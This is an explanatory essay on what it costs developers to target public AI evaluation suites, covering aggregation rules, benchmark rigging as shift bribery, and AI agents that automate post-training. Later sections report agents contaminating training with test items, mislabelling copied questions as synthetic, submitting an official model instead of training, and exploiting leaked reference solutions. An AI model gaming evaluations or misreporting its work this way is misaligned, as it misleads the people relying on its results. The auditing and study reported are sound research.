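# The cost of targeting every component of a public evaluation suite

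## What it means to target a public suite, and what the cost consists of

An evaluation suite is a set of tests for AI models whose results a publisher reports together, usually with one overall score or ranking. Each test is a component, with its own items (the questions or tasks), prompt format and scoring method. A suite's breadth is the number of its components and how much they differ in format and in the skills they test. Publishers favour broad suites partly because a single test samples only a little of what a model can do, and partly because they hope many tests are harder to game than one. When the list of tests is public, whether a broad suite is harder to game depends on what it costs a developer to prepare for each component, and on how the total cost grows as the publisher adds components.

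### A suite and its overall score

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a widely quoted suite, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the nine components of version 5.0.1, with the weight of each:

| Component | Weight | What the model produces | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Files for a simulated multi-week office project | Rubric checks and head-to-head comparisons, combined into one rating |
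| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Workflows across simulated business apps | Share of objectives met; zero after any guardrail violation |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Free-form answer drawn from a long PDF | Credit only for meeting every criterion |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Code changes to open-source projects | Tests and a rubric; zero after failing any blocking check |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Work done on a command line | Pass or fail on a test suite |
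| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Scientific work done on a command line | Pass or fail on a test suite |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | Python functions, formulas or numbers | Official grading server |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Open answer | Accuracy (10%) and avoiding hallucination (5%) |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Open answer | A language model checks the answer for equality with the correct one |

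The overall score is a weighted average, the sum of each component's score multiplied by its weight. A gain of 5 points on FrontierCode therefore raises the index by 0.75 points, and the same gain on GDP.pdf raises it by 0.25. A weighted average is one kind of aggregation rule, a formula that turns component scores into an overall score or ranking. Another is mean win rate, which takes the share of rival models that a model matches or beats on each component and averages it over the components. Under this rule, a gain on a component adds nothing if the model still matches or beats only the same rivals.

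Anyone can see from such a page what the publisher will reward. Artificial Analysis also publishes prompts, a sample dataset for AA-Briefcase and the software in which the model works through that component's tasks. A developer who wants a higher index score knows before training starts that two components use a command line with pass-or-fail tests and together carry a quarter of the weight. The developer also knows that confident wrong answers on AA-Omniscience lose points, separately from the points missed by not giving the right answer. Targeting means choosing data, formats or training to prepare a model for a known component because that component will count. A held-out test is one the developer did not target, so it can help check whether gains extend beyond the suite.

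Older benchmarks left less room for this. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Incentives* that machine learning benchmarks used to come with a fixed training set that every competitor had to use. Language model benchmarks typically supply only the test items and a scoring procedure, and developers choose their own training data.

### The test set and the test task

Training on the test set means training on the test items or copies of them. Nobody defends this, because the score of a model that has memorised the answers is poor evidence of how it would do on new questions. Training on the test task means training on material that resembles a test's items or format without containing the items themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, where they write that the practice "is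 not a malpractice".

Their reasons are partly practical. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, but users want it to answer questions and solve problems, and developers do a lot of legitimate engineering to close that gap. Several developers, including the makers of Qwen and Olmo, have put instruction data (examples of requests with good responses) into the first, general phase of training. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of its training text to look more like question answering. Each of these steps makes a model more useful and also brings it closer to the tests, with no obvious line between the two effects. Chen and colleagues add that benchmark rules often do not prohibit this kind of preparation, and that outsiders can hardly detect it.

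Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Mexico City Olympics, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. Afterwards, the organisers left everyone free to train at altitude rather than banning it.

Targeting a public suite can distort a ranking even when the rules allow it. In a comparison of 56 models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that those trained after November 2023 outscored older ones with equal training compute by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The gap nearly disappeared after the researchers gave every model the same task-specific training, so the newer models had apparently led mainly because they were better prepared for the tests.

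A developer can keep test items out of its training data and still train on tasks close to them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three earlier versions of Terminal-Bench, to find identical passages, near-duplicates and overlap in meaning. Such checks catch copied and closely reworded items, but a new task that exercises the same skills in the same setting can pass. It should pass if the rule is only that test items stay out of training.

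The distinction also limits what secrecy can achieve. Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private test sets to 40% in version 4.2 of its index to make gaming harder, and raised the weight of components with private tasks or answers to 45% in version 4.3. A developer cannot train on items it has never seen, but the components' names, formats and scoring rules remain public, and those are enough to train on the test task.

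### The means of targeting

Developers have four main ways to target a public suite. They can teach a model the prompt and answer format, so that it puts a letter, a boxed number or a code patch where the grader will look for one. They can select existing data for its effect on test scores. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 did this when they chose their data mixtures through extensive trial runs scored on benchmarks. Developers can also generate synthetic data by having a model write new training examples in the style of a component. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* found that this can inflate scores as much as training on the test set. Finally, they can use reinforcement learning on similar tasks, in which the model makes many attempts, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that scored well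 more likely.

Some ways of targeting a suite help on more components than others. Teaching a model to answer in the expected format may help on every component that shares the format, whereas a thousand synthetic office projects may help only on AA-Briefcase.

### A simple account of the cost

Suppose a developer wants to raise its model by some chosen amount on each of *n* components. The total cost is then

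C(n) = F + (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) + I(n) − T(n)

F is the one-off setup cost, which covers staff, software for generating and filtering data, and infrastructure for running evaluations. Each c is the cost of targeting one component alone, including its data, its training runs and the time spent studying its scoring rule. I(n) is the cost of interference, which is the spending needed to recover points that one component loses when training targets another. T(n) is the saving from transfer, which is the spending avoided when training for one component also improves another.

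For some components, c has been small. To prepare models for MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 100,000 existing examples from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 from two public collections of mathematics problems. This took minimal computing compared with the models' original training. Current components probably cost more to target. A practice version of AA-Briefcase needs a plausible business problem, source files and a way to grade the finished documents, and a single attempt can take up to 500 steps.

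The size of c also depends on how many points the developer wants. Chen and colleagues assume that preparing for a benchmark gets more expensive as it goes on, because the easy data comes first, and that each further unit of effort adds fewer points. Their training runs with five sizes of Qwen2.5 fit the assumption about returns: accuracy on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, rose quickly at first and then flattened. A developer with a limited budget will therefore often do better by going after the early points on several components than by maximizing its score on one. A broader suite offers more of these early points, though each counts for less in the average.

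The marginal cost is the extra cost of targeting one more component, given those already targeted. In the formula, it is the new component's own c, plus the interference it adds, minus the transfer it adds. It excludes F, which the developer has already incurred, so the average cost can fall while the total rises. Suppose setup costs 100 units, each component costs 10, and there is no transfer or interference. Targeting one component costs 110 units, targeting ten costs 200 (20 each), and targeting twenty costs 300 (15 each). The average falls as components are added, even though each one adds 10 units to the total.

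Transfer makes the total cost rise more slowly. If each component after the first arrives with 4 units of its work already done, ten components cost 164 units instead of 200. The total would fall only if a new component saved more work on the others than it required itself, which is possible but a much stronger claim than that developers reuse their tools. Interference makes the total rise faster. If there is no transfer and each new component adds 1 unit of repair work for every component already targeted, the average cost falls until the fourteenth component and then starts to rise. A developer's report that its cost per test has fallen therefore doesn't show how much the next test will cost.

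*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) gives each component a fixed cost and asks which ones a developer must train on to reach the top of a ranking. It considers training on the benchmark data itself and assumes that this changes scores only on the chosen components. In the formula above, F, I and T would all be zero. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that leaked test data may in practice lower scores on other tasks. They also list a greater chance of detection among the deterrents to training on many datasets. This matters much less for training on the test task, which is hard to detect and usually allowed.

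### What a point of overall score costs

Developers who care about their rank will look more at the cost per point of overall score than at the cost per component. In an invented example, a suite has ten equally weighted components. A developer spends 10 units on tailored data for one component and gains 5 points there. The mean rises by 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5, at a cost of 20 units per point of overall score. If the developer instead spends the 10 units on a format fix that lifts eight components by 2 points each, the mean rises by 16 ÷ 10 = 1.6, at a cost of about 6 units per point. The fix adds fewer points to any single component but raises the overall score about three times as much for the same spending.

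Suppose the publisher doubles the suite to twenty components. The tailored data now lifts the mean by only 0.25, so a point of overall score costs 40 units. If eight of the ten new components share the format, the format fix lifts sixteen components and still costs about 6 units per point. If none of them does, its cost doubles to 12.5. For the format fix, then, the less the new tests have in common with the old ones, the more they raise the cost of targeting the suite.

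Interference can reduce the benefit of targeting just as quickly. If the tailored data in the ten-component suite also lowers three other components by 1 point each, the net gain is 2 points instead of 5. The mean then rises by 0.2, and each point of improvement in the mean takes 50 units instead of 20.

Unequal weights also change the resources needed to raise the overall score through each component. If 10 units of resources raised any component of the Intelligence Index by 5 points, gaining one index point would take about 13 units through FrontierCode and 40 through GDP.pdf. A public suite can therefore list more components than a developer has reason to target.

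This arithmetic does not show whether a point gained by targeting the suite reflects a better model. Two developers can spend the same amount for the same rise, one with a model that has also improved on held-out tests and the other with a model that has improved nowhere else. People disagree about both the cost of targeting a broad public suite and what the spending achieves, and there are three main positions. The first is that every component adds its own cost, so a suite with enough different tests becomes too expensive to target as a whole. The second is that shared setup and transfer make each further component cheaper to target than the last, so adding components gives less and less protection. The third is that a developer who targets enough different tests ends up with a broadly better model, so the spending produces much of what the suite was meant to measure.

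## The case that a broader suite costs more to target

The designers of two of the best-known broad suites wanted breadth mainly for coverage. BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark) is a collection of more than 200 language tasks, and anyone can submit a new one. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BIG-bench's designers thought existing benchmarks were too narrow to show what language models could do or to predict what they would do next. They also wanted to end a cycle in which researchers replaced benchmarks once models matched people on them.

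Stanford University's HELM had similar aims. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) asked for wide coverage, openness about what was missing, several measures besides accuracy, and the same test conditions for every model. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of its 16 core components. Their own tests raised the figure to 96%, which left developers less room to report only flattering results.

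Those are reasons to want a broad suite even if nobody games it. The argument that breadth also makes targeting expensive needs separate support.

### Why each component might add to the bill

Components can differ enough that each needs its own training data and checks. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) describes a suite of only five components with four kinds of grading. Two components are multiple-choice tests, graded by software that finds the chosen option in the model's answer. On IFEval, a script checks whether the model obeyed instructions such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. On WildBench, three language models score replies to users against checklists, and on Omni-MATH, three models judge whether answers to olympiad-level problems are right. Training on olympiad mathematics is unlikely to teach a model to follow formatting instructions like those in IFEval. A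 developer who targets all five components needs several kinds of training examples and a working copy of each grader.

The checks also cost money. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a suite of HELM's size on one model can take more than $10,000 or 4,000 hours of processor time, and a developer who is tuning a model will want to test many versions. Perlitz and colleagues found that a tenth of the items in each component gave nearly the same ranking as the full suite, but leaving out whole components made the ranking much less reliable. A developer can therefore avoid much of the expense by running fewer items, but still has to run every component.

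A developer's computing time before a release is limited too, so training for one component leaves less time for the others. A developer with time to train on 100,000 tailored examples could use 10,000 for each of ten components, but only 2,000 for each of fifty. Each extra component may also increase interference.

Each component also counts for less in a broader suite. In the first HELM Capabilities results, Gemini 2.0 Flash led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.679 to 0.674, mainly because of its score on Omni-MATH. With five equally weighted components, Claude could have closed that gap with about 2.5 more points on any one of them. In a suite of fifty, closing the same gap would have taken 25 more points on one component, or half a point more on every component.

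Finally, a developer who trains on test datasets risks getting caught. If each dataset carried an independent 5% risk of exposure, using ten would bring a 40% chance of exposure, and using 22 would bring a 68% chance. The real risk is unknown and may be much smaller for the leading closed models because, as Gordienko and colleagues note, their developers keep the training data secret.

### Components as voters, training as bribery

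Gordienko and colleagues recast the argument as a problem about elections. The models are the candidates, each component is a voter who ranks them by score, and the aggregation rule is the voting system. When a developer trains a model on a component's data, that model moves up the component's ranking while the others keep their relative order. This has the same effect as bribing a voter to favour one candidate, which voting researchers call shift bribery.

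The price of each bribe stays the same however far the model rises on that component. The problem is then to decide whether the developer can put the model in first place by bribing a set of components within its budget.

Gordienko and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard under Borda count, a voting system in which a model earns one point for each rival it beats on each component. Borda count and mean win rate produce the same ranking if no two models tie on a component, so the proof also covers mean win rate. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists think none exists.

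This gives the publisher very little protection. The difficulty is in finding the cheapest set of components and doesn't affect the expense of training on them, so a developer can skip the search and train on everything. NP-hardness also describes only the worst case. *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (Walsh, 2010) made this point about ordinary elections, where theoretical results suggested that manipulation might often be easy in practice.

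A developer could also settle for a nearly optimal set. If all components cost the same, a known algorithm quickly finds a set no larger than one and a half times the minimum, plus one. If the minimum were 20 components, it would return at most 31. Exact answers are also feasible for suites of ordinary size. Gordienko and colleagues computed them for thousands of models on a laptop in about two hours, including the statistical tests.

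### How many components it takes to reach first place

More usefully, Gordienko and colleagues calculate the smallest number of components a developer must train on, for a given model, suite and aggregation rule, for the model to rank first or tie for first.

Under the mean, the calculation is short. Let *m* be the number of components and Δ the gap between the model's average score and the leader's. Sort the gains that training could produce from largest to smallest, G₁, G₂ and so on. The answer is the smallest *k* for which

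G₁ + G₂ + … + G_k ≥ m × Δ

Suppose a suite has ten components, each scored from 0 to 1, and a model's average score is 0.03 behind the leader's. The model must gain 10 × 0.03 = 0.30 points in total to catch up. Its distances from full marks on the ten components are 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. If training on a component brings full marks, the developer needs to target only one, because the largest possible gain is 0.40. If training closes only a quarter of each distance, the four largest gains are 0.10, 0.0875, 0.075 and 0.0625. The developer then needs all four, which add up to 0.325, because the first three add up to only 0.2625. If training closes only an eighth of each distance, targeting all ten components yields 0.2875, and the model can't reach first place.

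If the publisher lists every component twice, the averages don't change, but the model needs a total gain of 20 × 0.03 = 0.60. It can get this by reaching full marks on two components, or by closing a quarter of the distance to full marks on eight. Both counts have doubled, but the developer needs no new data, because whatever prepares a model for a component also prepares it for the copy. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, accordingly treat a suite made of copies as a single test.

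New components don't always raise the number that must be targeted, either. If the publisher instead adds ten on which the model and the leader score the same, the gap in their averages halves to 0.015, but the total gain needed stays at 0.30. Full marks on one component are still enough. A broader suite makes first place harder to reach only if the model trails on some of the added components.

Gordienko and colleagues compare the mean and mean win rate with two other rules:

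- **Median.** Each model's overall score is the middle one of its component scores. A model reaches first place once about half of its scores are at least as high as the best median among its rivals.
- **Pairwise majority.** The winner must match or beat every rival on at least half of the components, though not necessarily the same half for each rival.

They applied all four to two sets of published results. One covers 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, as tested by HELM. The other covers 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, and comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They gave each model in turn full marks on every component chosen for training. The table shows how many components the median model needed, both among all models and among the quarter with the highest mean scores.

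| Aggregation rule | MMLU, all models (of 57) | MMLU, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard, all models (of 24) | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 6.5 | 13 | 9 |
| Median | 23 | 9.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 21 | 22 | 18 |

Winning under mean win rate requires targeting by far the most components. On MMLU, it takes 78% of the subjects, compared with 28% under the mean, and on BIG-Bench Hard it takes 92% of the tasks, compared with 54%. Under the median and pairwise majority, the count can never exceed about half the suite, because a model with full marks on half the components already wins. That maximum is 29 subjects on MMLU and 12 tasks on BIG-Bench Hard, and the typical model has to target that many in three of the four combinations of rule and benchmark.

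Mean win rate, which averages the share of rivals matched or beaten, has no such ceiling, and it counts a 30-point lead the same as a one-point lead. Under the mean score, a model that scores 100% where the leader scores 70% can offset 30 points of losses elsewhere. Suppose a model beats half of several thousand rivals on each of 24 components, while the leader beats 95% of them. Each component on which training brings the model to the top raises its mean win rate by 0.5 ÷ 24, or about 0.021. The model needs to gain 0.45 to catch the leader, which takes 22 components.

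Choosing the most rewarding components also helps less under mean win rate than under the mean. On MMLU, it reduced the number of subjects a typical model needed by 43% under the mean and 10% under mean win rate, compared with a case where every subject offered the average gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reductions were 19% and 8%.

The figures for all models describe the middle of the field, but a developer with a chance of first place usually starts near the top. The strongest quarter of models on MMLU typically needed only 6.5 subjects under the mean rule, about a ninth of the suite. Three of the 22 models could lead with five subjects or fewer, including the existing leader, which needed none, while under mean win rate only the existing leader could. On BIG-Bench Hard, models with more than 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) typically needed 8 tasks under the mean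 and 14 under mean win rate.

### From a count of components to a cost

These counts measure cost only if every component takes the same money and effort to target. Gordienko and colleagues also tried setting each component's cost to its number of test items. MMLU's subjects range from 100 items to 1,534, so a developer can lower the total by choosing small ones. Reaching first place typically required targeting subjects that held 16% of all items under the mean and 60% under mean win rate, both well below the corresponding shares of subjects. BIG-Bench Hard's tasks are closer in size, and its shares hardly changed. Mean win rate remained the most costly rule to target on both suites. But as Gordienko and colleagues note, the number of test items doesn't measure the cost of training, and different component costs could change the comparison.

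Two other assumptions make targeting look easier than it is. The first is that targeting a component earns full marks on it. This is plausible if the model has memorised the answers, but training on similar material usually brings smaller gains. In the worked example, smaller gains raise the number of components that must be targeted from one to four. The second assumption is that there is no interference, which could also raise the number.

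Leaving out transfer has the opposite effect, and it matters most for MMLU. All 57 subjects share one multiple-choice format, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prepared models for the whole test with a single set of examples. The 44.5 subjects that a typical model needs under mean win rate may therefore require only one set of examples, or a handful of sets if law and chemistry need separate material. Publishers don't always treat the subjects as separate either. HELM Lite, HELM's 2023 suite, counted five of them as a single component.

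BIG-Bench Hard is a better test of the argument because its tasks range from working out dates to evaluating logical expressions. Even so, *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes a selection process that admitted only tasks graded by multiple choice or by exact match with the right answer. Teaching a model to answer in those two ways therefore completes part of the work of targeting every task. The size of that part depends on whether gains carry over between tasks, and a calculation that assumes there is no transfer cannot show this.

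Another reason the number of components is a poor guide to breadth is that many components can rank models in much the same way. Zhang and Hardt measure a suite's diversity by how much its components' rankings of models differ, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for rankings that look random. GLUE, an older language suite with nine components, scored 0.16, while the Open LLM Leaderboard scored 0.82 with only six. Components that rank models differently don't necessarily have separate preparation costs, but if they all rank models alike, there is little reason to expect that each one needs its own training.

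Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse suites had less stable rankings. They simulated replacing some of the correct answers in a component with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models there without changing their order and, in effect, lowers the component's weight. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, such changes could move a model by 86% of the length of the ranking, compared with 33% on SuperGLUE, whose diversity was 0.13. A publisher who adds very different components to make a suite harder to target may therefore end up with a ranking that depends heavily on how much each component counts.

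### Why HELM gave up mean win rate

On these results, a publisher worried about targeting should choose mean win rate. HELM used it for years and then dropped it. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) had defended it in *HELM Lite*, arguing that averaging scores makes little sense when components use different measures. They conceded that a model's win rate means nothing by itself, because it depends on which other models it is compared with.

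In 2025, Xu and colleagues switched to the mean score for HELM Capabilities, after converting WildBench's scale of 1 to 10 to the 0-to-1 scale of the other components. They gave that same dependence on the set of models as one reason. The other was that tiny differences in score can reverse the order of models on a component and so change their win rates. (HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026, and HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new evaluations on its leaderboards.)

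Where scores are close together, mean win rate may be easier to target than the results of Gordienko and colleagues suggest, because it is sensitive to tiny differences. If eleven models score within one point of each other on a component, slightly more than one extra point could take the lowest from beating none of the others to beating all ten. In a suite of ten components, that would add 10 percentage points to the model's mean win rate, but only about 0.1 points to its mean score. Gordienko and colleagues count this small gain as no easier to achieve than full marks.

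A model can reach the top without targeting any component, because its rank can depend on which other models are included. Perlitz and colleagues found that two leading models on HELM, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere's XXL, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included a weaker model, Cohere Medium. Adding a model that is slightly worse than one existing model at everything gives the existing model a win on every component, while other strong models beat the added model only on some. Zhang and Hardt construct a case in which two models tie for first place over nine components. Adding a third model that ranks immediately below one of them on every component puts that one ahead, even though the original models keep the same order on each component.

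Developers often release a model in several sizes, so near-copies can enter a ranking without any intention to game it. Perlitz and colleagues point out that someone could also deliberately lift a model to first place by submitting many others that are almost as good but make one extra mistake on each component. This would require no tailored training data for any component, and a longer list of components would add little to the cost of making the copies. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related weakness in rankings based on users' votes, where each near-copy gives its maker another chance of a lucky result.

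## The case that each further component costs less than the last

Tailored training data can also be cheap if the developer already owns the means of making it. The one-off setup cost F then includes a teacher model (a stronger model whose answers become training examples) and computers for training, as well as staff and software. Most developers would pay for all of this anyway, because they need the same equipment to build any competitive model, so even F may include little spending specific to the suite.

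The publisher supplies the specification for free, and some older tests also come with a training set. When a publisher adds another mathematics test, the developer may only have to change what it asks the teacher to write. Some fixes also help with many components at once, such as teaching a model to stop when it has finished its answer.

Shared setup lowers the average cost per component, but the marginal cost falls only if later components need less work or if earlier work has already covered more of what they need. That is easy to believe of a tenth multiple-choice test, but harder to believe of tests in which the model has to operate software.

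### Environments for agent tests

An agent test gives a model a task that takes many steps and requires software tools. AutomationBench-AA, for example, uses simulated business apps. To train a model for such a test, a developer usually needs an environment, which consists of working software, tasks and a grader that scores the results.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say a cloned website usually costs about $20,000. This is a market estimate from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the AI industry, not a figure from a laboratory's accounts. They report that more than 35 companies sell environments and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of cloned sites to train its ChatGPT Agent. Two hundred sites at that price would cost $4 million.

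A developer pays for a cloned site once and can reuse it for later models. It can also use the records of earlier training runs in other stages of training. Environments built for different programs can be combined. For example, a chat app, a browser and a code editor can simulate a software job in which a colleague changes the request halfway through. A developer that owned simulated office apps for AutomationBench-AA could presumably set longer projects in them to prepare for AA-Briefcase.

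The tasks are a separate expense. According to Kourabi and Patel, doctors, lawyers and finance specialists design tasks for their own fields, write solutions and specify what earns a reward, typically on contracts of at least three months. A developer that has paid accountants to do this still has to find lawyers for a law component.

Coding tasks need much less human work, because open-source projects already contain problems, solutions and tests. Kourabi and Patel describe the method behind SWE-rebench, a large collection of such tasks. The method starts from 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A language model works out how to install each project, and software then runs the project's tests with and without the change. A task qualifies only if at least one test fails before the change, every failing test passes after it, and nothing that worked before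 breaks. Fewer than 5% of the pull requests yield a usable task, leaving 21,336, but processing the rejects takes mostly computing time. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

A developer with such a pipeline has a head start on FrontierCode, although the pipeline produces only tests, not the rubric or the blocking checks.

Developers can also automate the construction of environments outside coding. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* describes a system that built 1,535 training tasks across 25 professional fields without human authors. One AI agent researches a real professional problem, and another turns it into an instruction, a working environment, a reference solution and a grader. A third agent, which sees only the instruction and the environment, then attempts the task. Its attempt exposes leaked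 answers, inconsistent scoring and work that the builder has accidentally done in advance. For example, if the environment already contains the function the agent was supposed to write, the task may only require changing one number. The system rebuilds such tasks and tries them again.

A teacher model attempted every task twice, and 2,852 of the attempts were good enough to train on. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on them improved its results on all 12 benchmarks tested, including two versions of Terminal-Bench and the original AutomationBench. One collection of environments can therefore serve several components of a suite. The result doesn't show how much better the model would have done with a separate collection for each benchmark.

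### PostTrainBench: handing the work to AI agents

If AI agents can do the targeting, an extra component may need hardly any staff time. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this. Each agent receives a target benchmark and a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. It also gets the benchmark's evaluation script, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI training. It has to find its own data and write its own training code.

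Four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters each, and seven benchmarks make 28 pairs. Agents may not train on test items, alter the evaluation software or submit a different model. A language model checks each run for cheating, and a run that breaks the rules gets the untrained model's score.

The overall score is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is inversely proportional to the gap between the scores of the base models and their official instruction-tuned versions. Benchmarks with small gaps therefore count most, and two of them, AIME and GPQA, together make up about 45% of the weight.

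In March 2026 the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6. By November the best result came from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a system in which several agents, all running the Chinese model GLM-5.2, divide the work. The table gives percentage scores averaged over the four base models.

| Benchmark | Skill | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6 | TrainExplorer | Official models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
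| Arena-Hard | Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | Calling software functions | 1.5 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (easy subset) | Medical conversations | 9.5 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 12.8 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Weighted average | | 7.5 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

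The March result was less impressive than a tripled score suggests. Base models reached 18.1 without any training when Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt and dropped the chat format. Much of the early gain came from getting models to answer in the expected form. The November result is well above 18.1, although it falls 12 points short of the official models. A single agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2.

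On BFCL, one agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own instruction-tuned version scored 67%. Rank and colleagues caution that Google was building a general-purpose model, while the agent had only one test to prepare for. A developer targeting a public suite falls somewhere between the two, because it has several tests to prepare for and also a product to sell.

*TrainExplorer* also illustrates the argument from shared setup. Before training starts, one of its agents consults a library of more than 300 research papers. The library covers the kinds of task in all seven benchmarks, so assembling it once helps with all of them. In trials with the smallest base model, the system scored 37.8 with this planning step and 32.5 without it.

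### The labour cost of one more component

Rank and colleagues estimate that renting the processor costs up to about $30 for each pair of model and benchmark, at $2.50 to $3 an hour. In one run they describe, Claude Opus 4.5 prepared Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. The agent found a public set of coding examples and wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, was too slow and hit a time limit after almost six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing configuration file and trained again. The model's score rose from 0 to 37.3% in 9 hours and 20 minutes, and fees for the agent came to $4.62.

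Targeting a component like HumanEval might once have taken an engineer days. The human work may now amount to writing an instruction and checking the result.

However, the benchmark leaves out some costs that a developer of a leading model would face. Training a model hundreds of times larger costs far more than $30. Rank and colleagues also supplied a working evaluation script for every benchmark, and building the equivalent for an agent test can be the most expensive part. Each run produces a separate model for a single benchmark, so the results don't show what happens when one model has to do well on all seven. A developer would still have to combine the seven sets of training data and repair any interference between them.

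PostTrainBench doesn't show a falling marginal cost either. Automation has made every benchmark cheap to target, but each run starts from scratch, so the seventh benchmark costs as much as the first. Seven benchmarks cost up to $210 in processor time for each base model, and fourteen would cost up to $420.

Supervising the agents also takes work. Rank and colleagues audited newly tested agents and found 23 cases of contamination across five of them. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, accounted for 12 of the cases in 84 runs. Agents loaded test sets as training data or copied test questions into examples that they labelled synthetic. In one case, Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted the official model. A developer that wants to train on the test task without using the test set has to check for all of this on every component.

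Some of the flagged behaviour would be ordinary targeting for a developer preparing for a public suite. Kimi K2.5 read HealthBench's evaluation files, extracted the themes and grading criteria, and wrote training data to match. Such a developer could use the same files as a free specification of what to train for.

### Automating the evaluation script as well

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated the part that PostTrainBench supplies. They wanted practice material for agents that train models, so they built a pipeline that turns published benchmarks into training targets. It searched three years of papers from seven conferences and the tasks on a public evaluation platform, and AI agents selected 547 candidates. For each candidate, an agent located the data, scoring method and code, installed the software and checked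 that the evaluation ran. This produced 315 working tasks, of which 281 remained after further filtering.

The 281 tasks left after filtering outnumber the components of almost any public suite. But the filters removed tasks that needed specialised infrastructure, had model-based graders that gave unstable verdicts, or scored something other than the text a model writes. These features make a component expensive to target, so the remaining tasks are weak evidence of what the expensive ones would cost.

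Gao and colleagues then recorded stronger models working on these tasks and trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 324 of the best sessions. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, and it completed a valid training run on all 28 pairs, up from 15. A developer can thus pay for skill at targeting once, as part of the setup cost, and apply that skill to each new test.

The trained model ranked first of five on GPQA but did worse on AIME and Arena-Hard. Attempts at difficult mathematics had rarely led to measurable gains, so few were kept as examples. Large gains on Arena-Hard often depend on copying a stronger teacher model, and none of the recorded sessions included that. A new component can therefore require a new method as well as new data.

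OpenAI saw similar limits when it ran a shorter version of PostTrainBench for its GPT-5.6 system card in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol was better than GPT-5.5 at choosing data and running experiments, but it often relied on a narrow set of strategies and did not reliably produce complete training plans for different models and goals. When models reasoned more, they sometimes tuned too closely to the evaluation, which lowered their final results.

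### Costs that grow with the list

Testing can grow faster than the suite. Suppose a developer makes ten trial versions of its model for each component it targets, and tests every version on the whole suite to catch interference. Ten components require 100 versions and 1,000 component tests. Twenty require 200 versions and 4,000 tests, so doubling the list quadruples the testing. Using a tenth of the items, as Perlitz and colleagues did, shortens each test, but the total still quadruples. The developer can avoid this by running the full suite less often, at the risk of discovering losses late.

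Graders need maintenance, particularly when a capable model makes millions of attempts to gain reward. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model company Poolside, describes an agent that found the reference solutions to coding tasks in version history that the test's makers had left in the files. Poolside removed the history and then found deeper exploits, including some that no repair to the benchmark could stop. A developer that trains on its own copy of a grader has the same problem and may teach its model the exploits.

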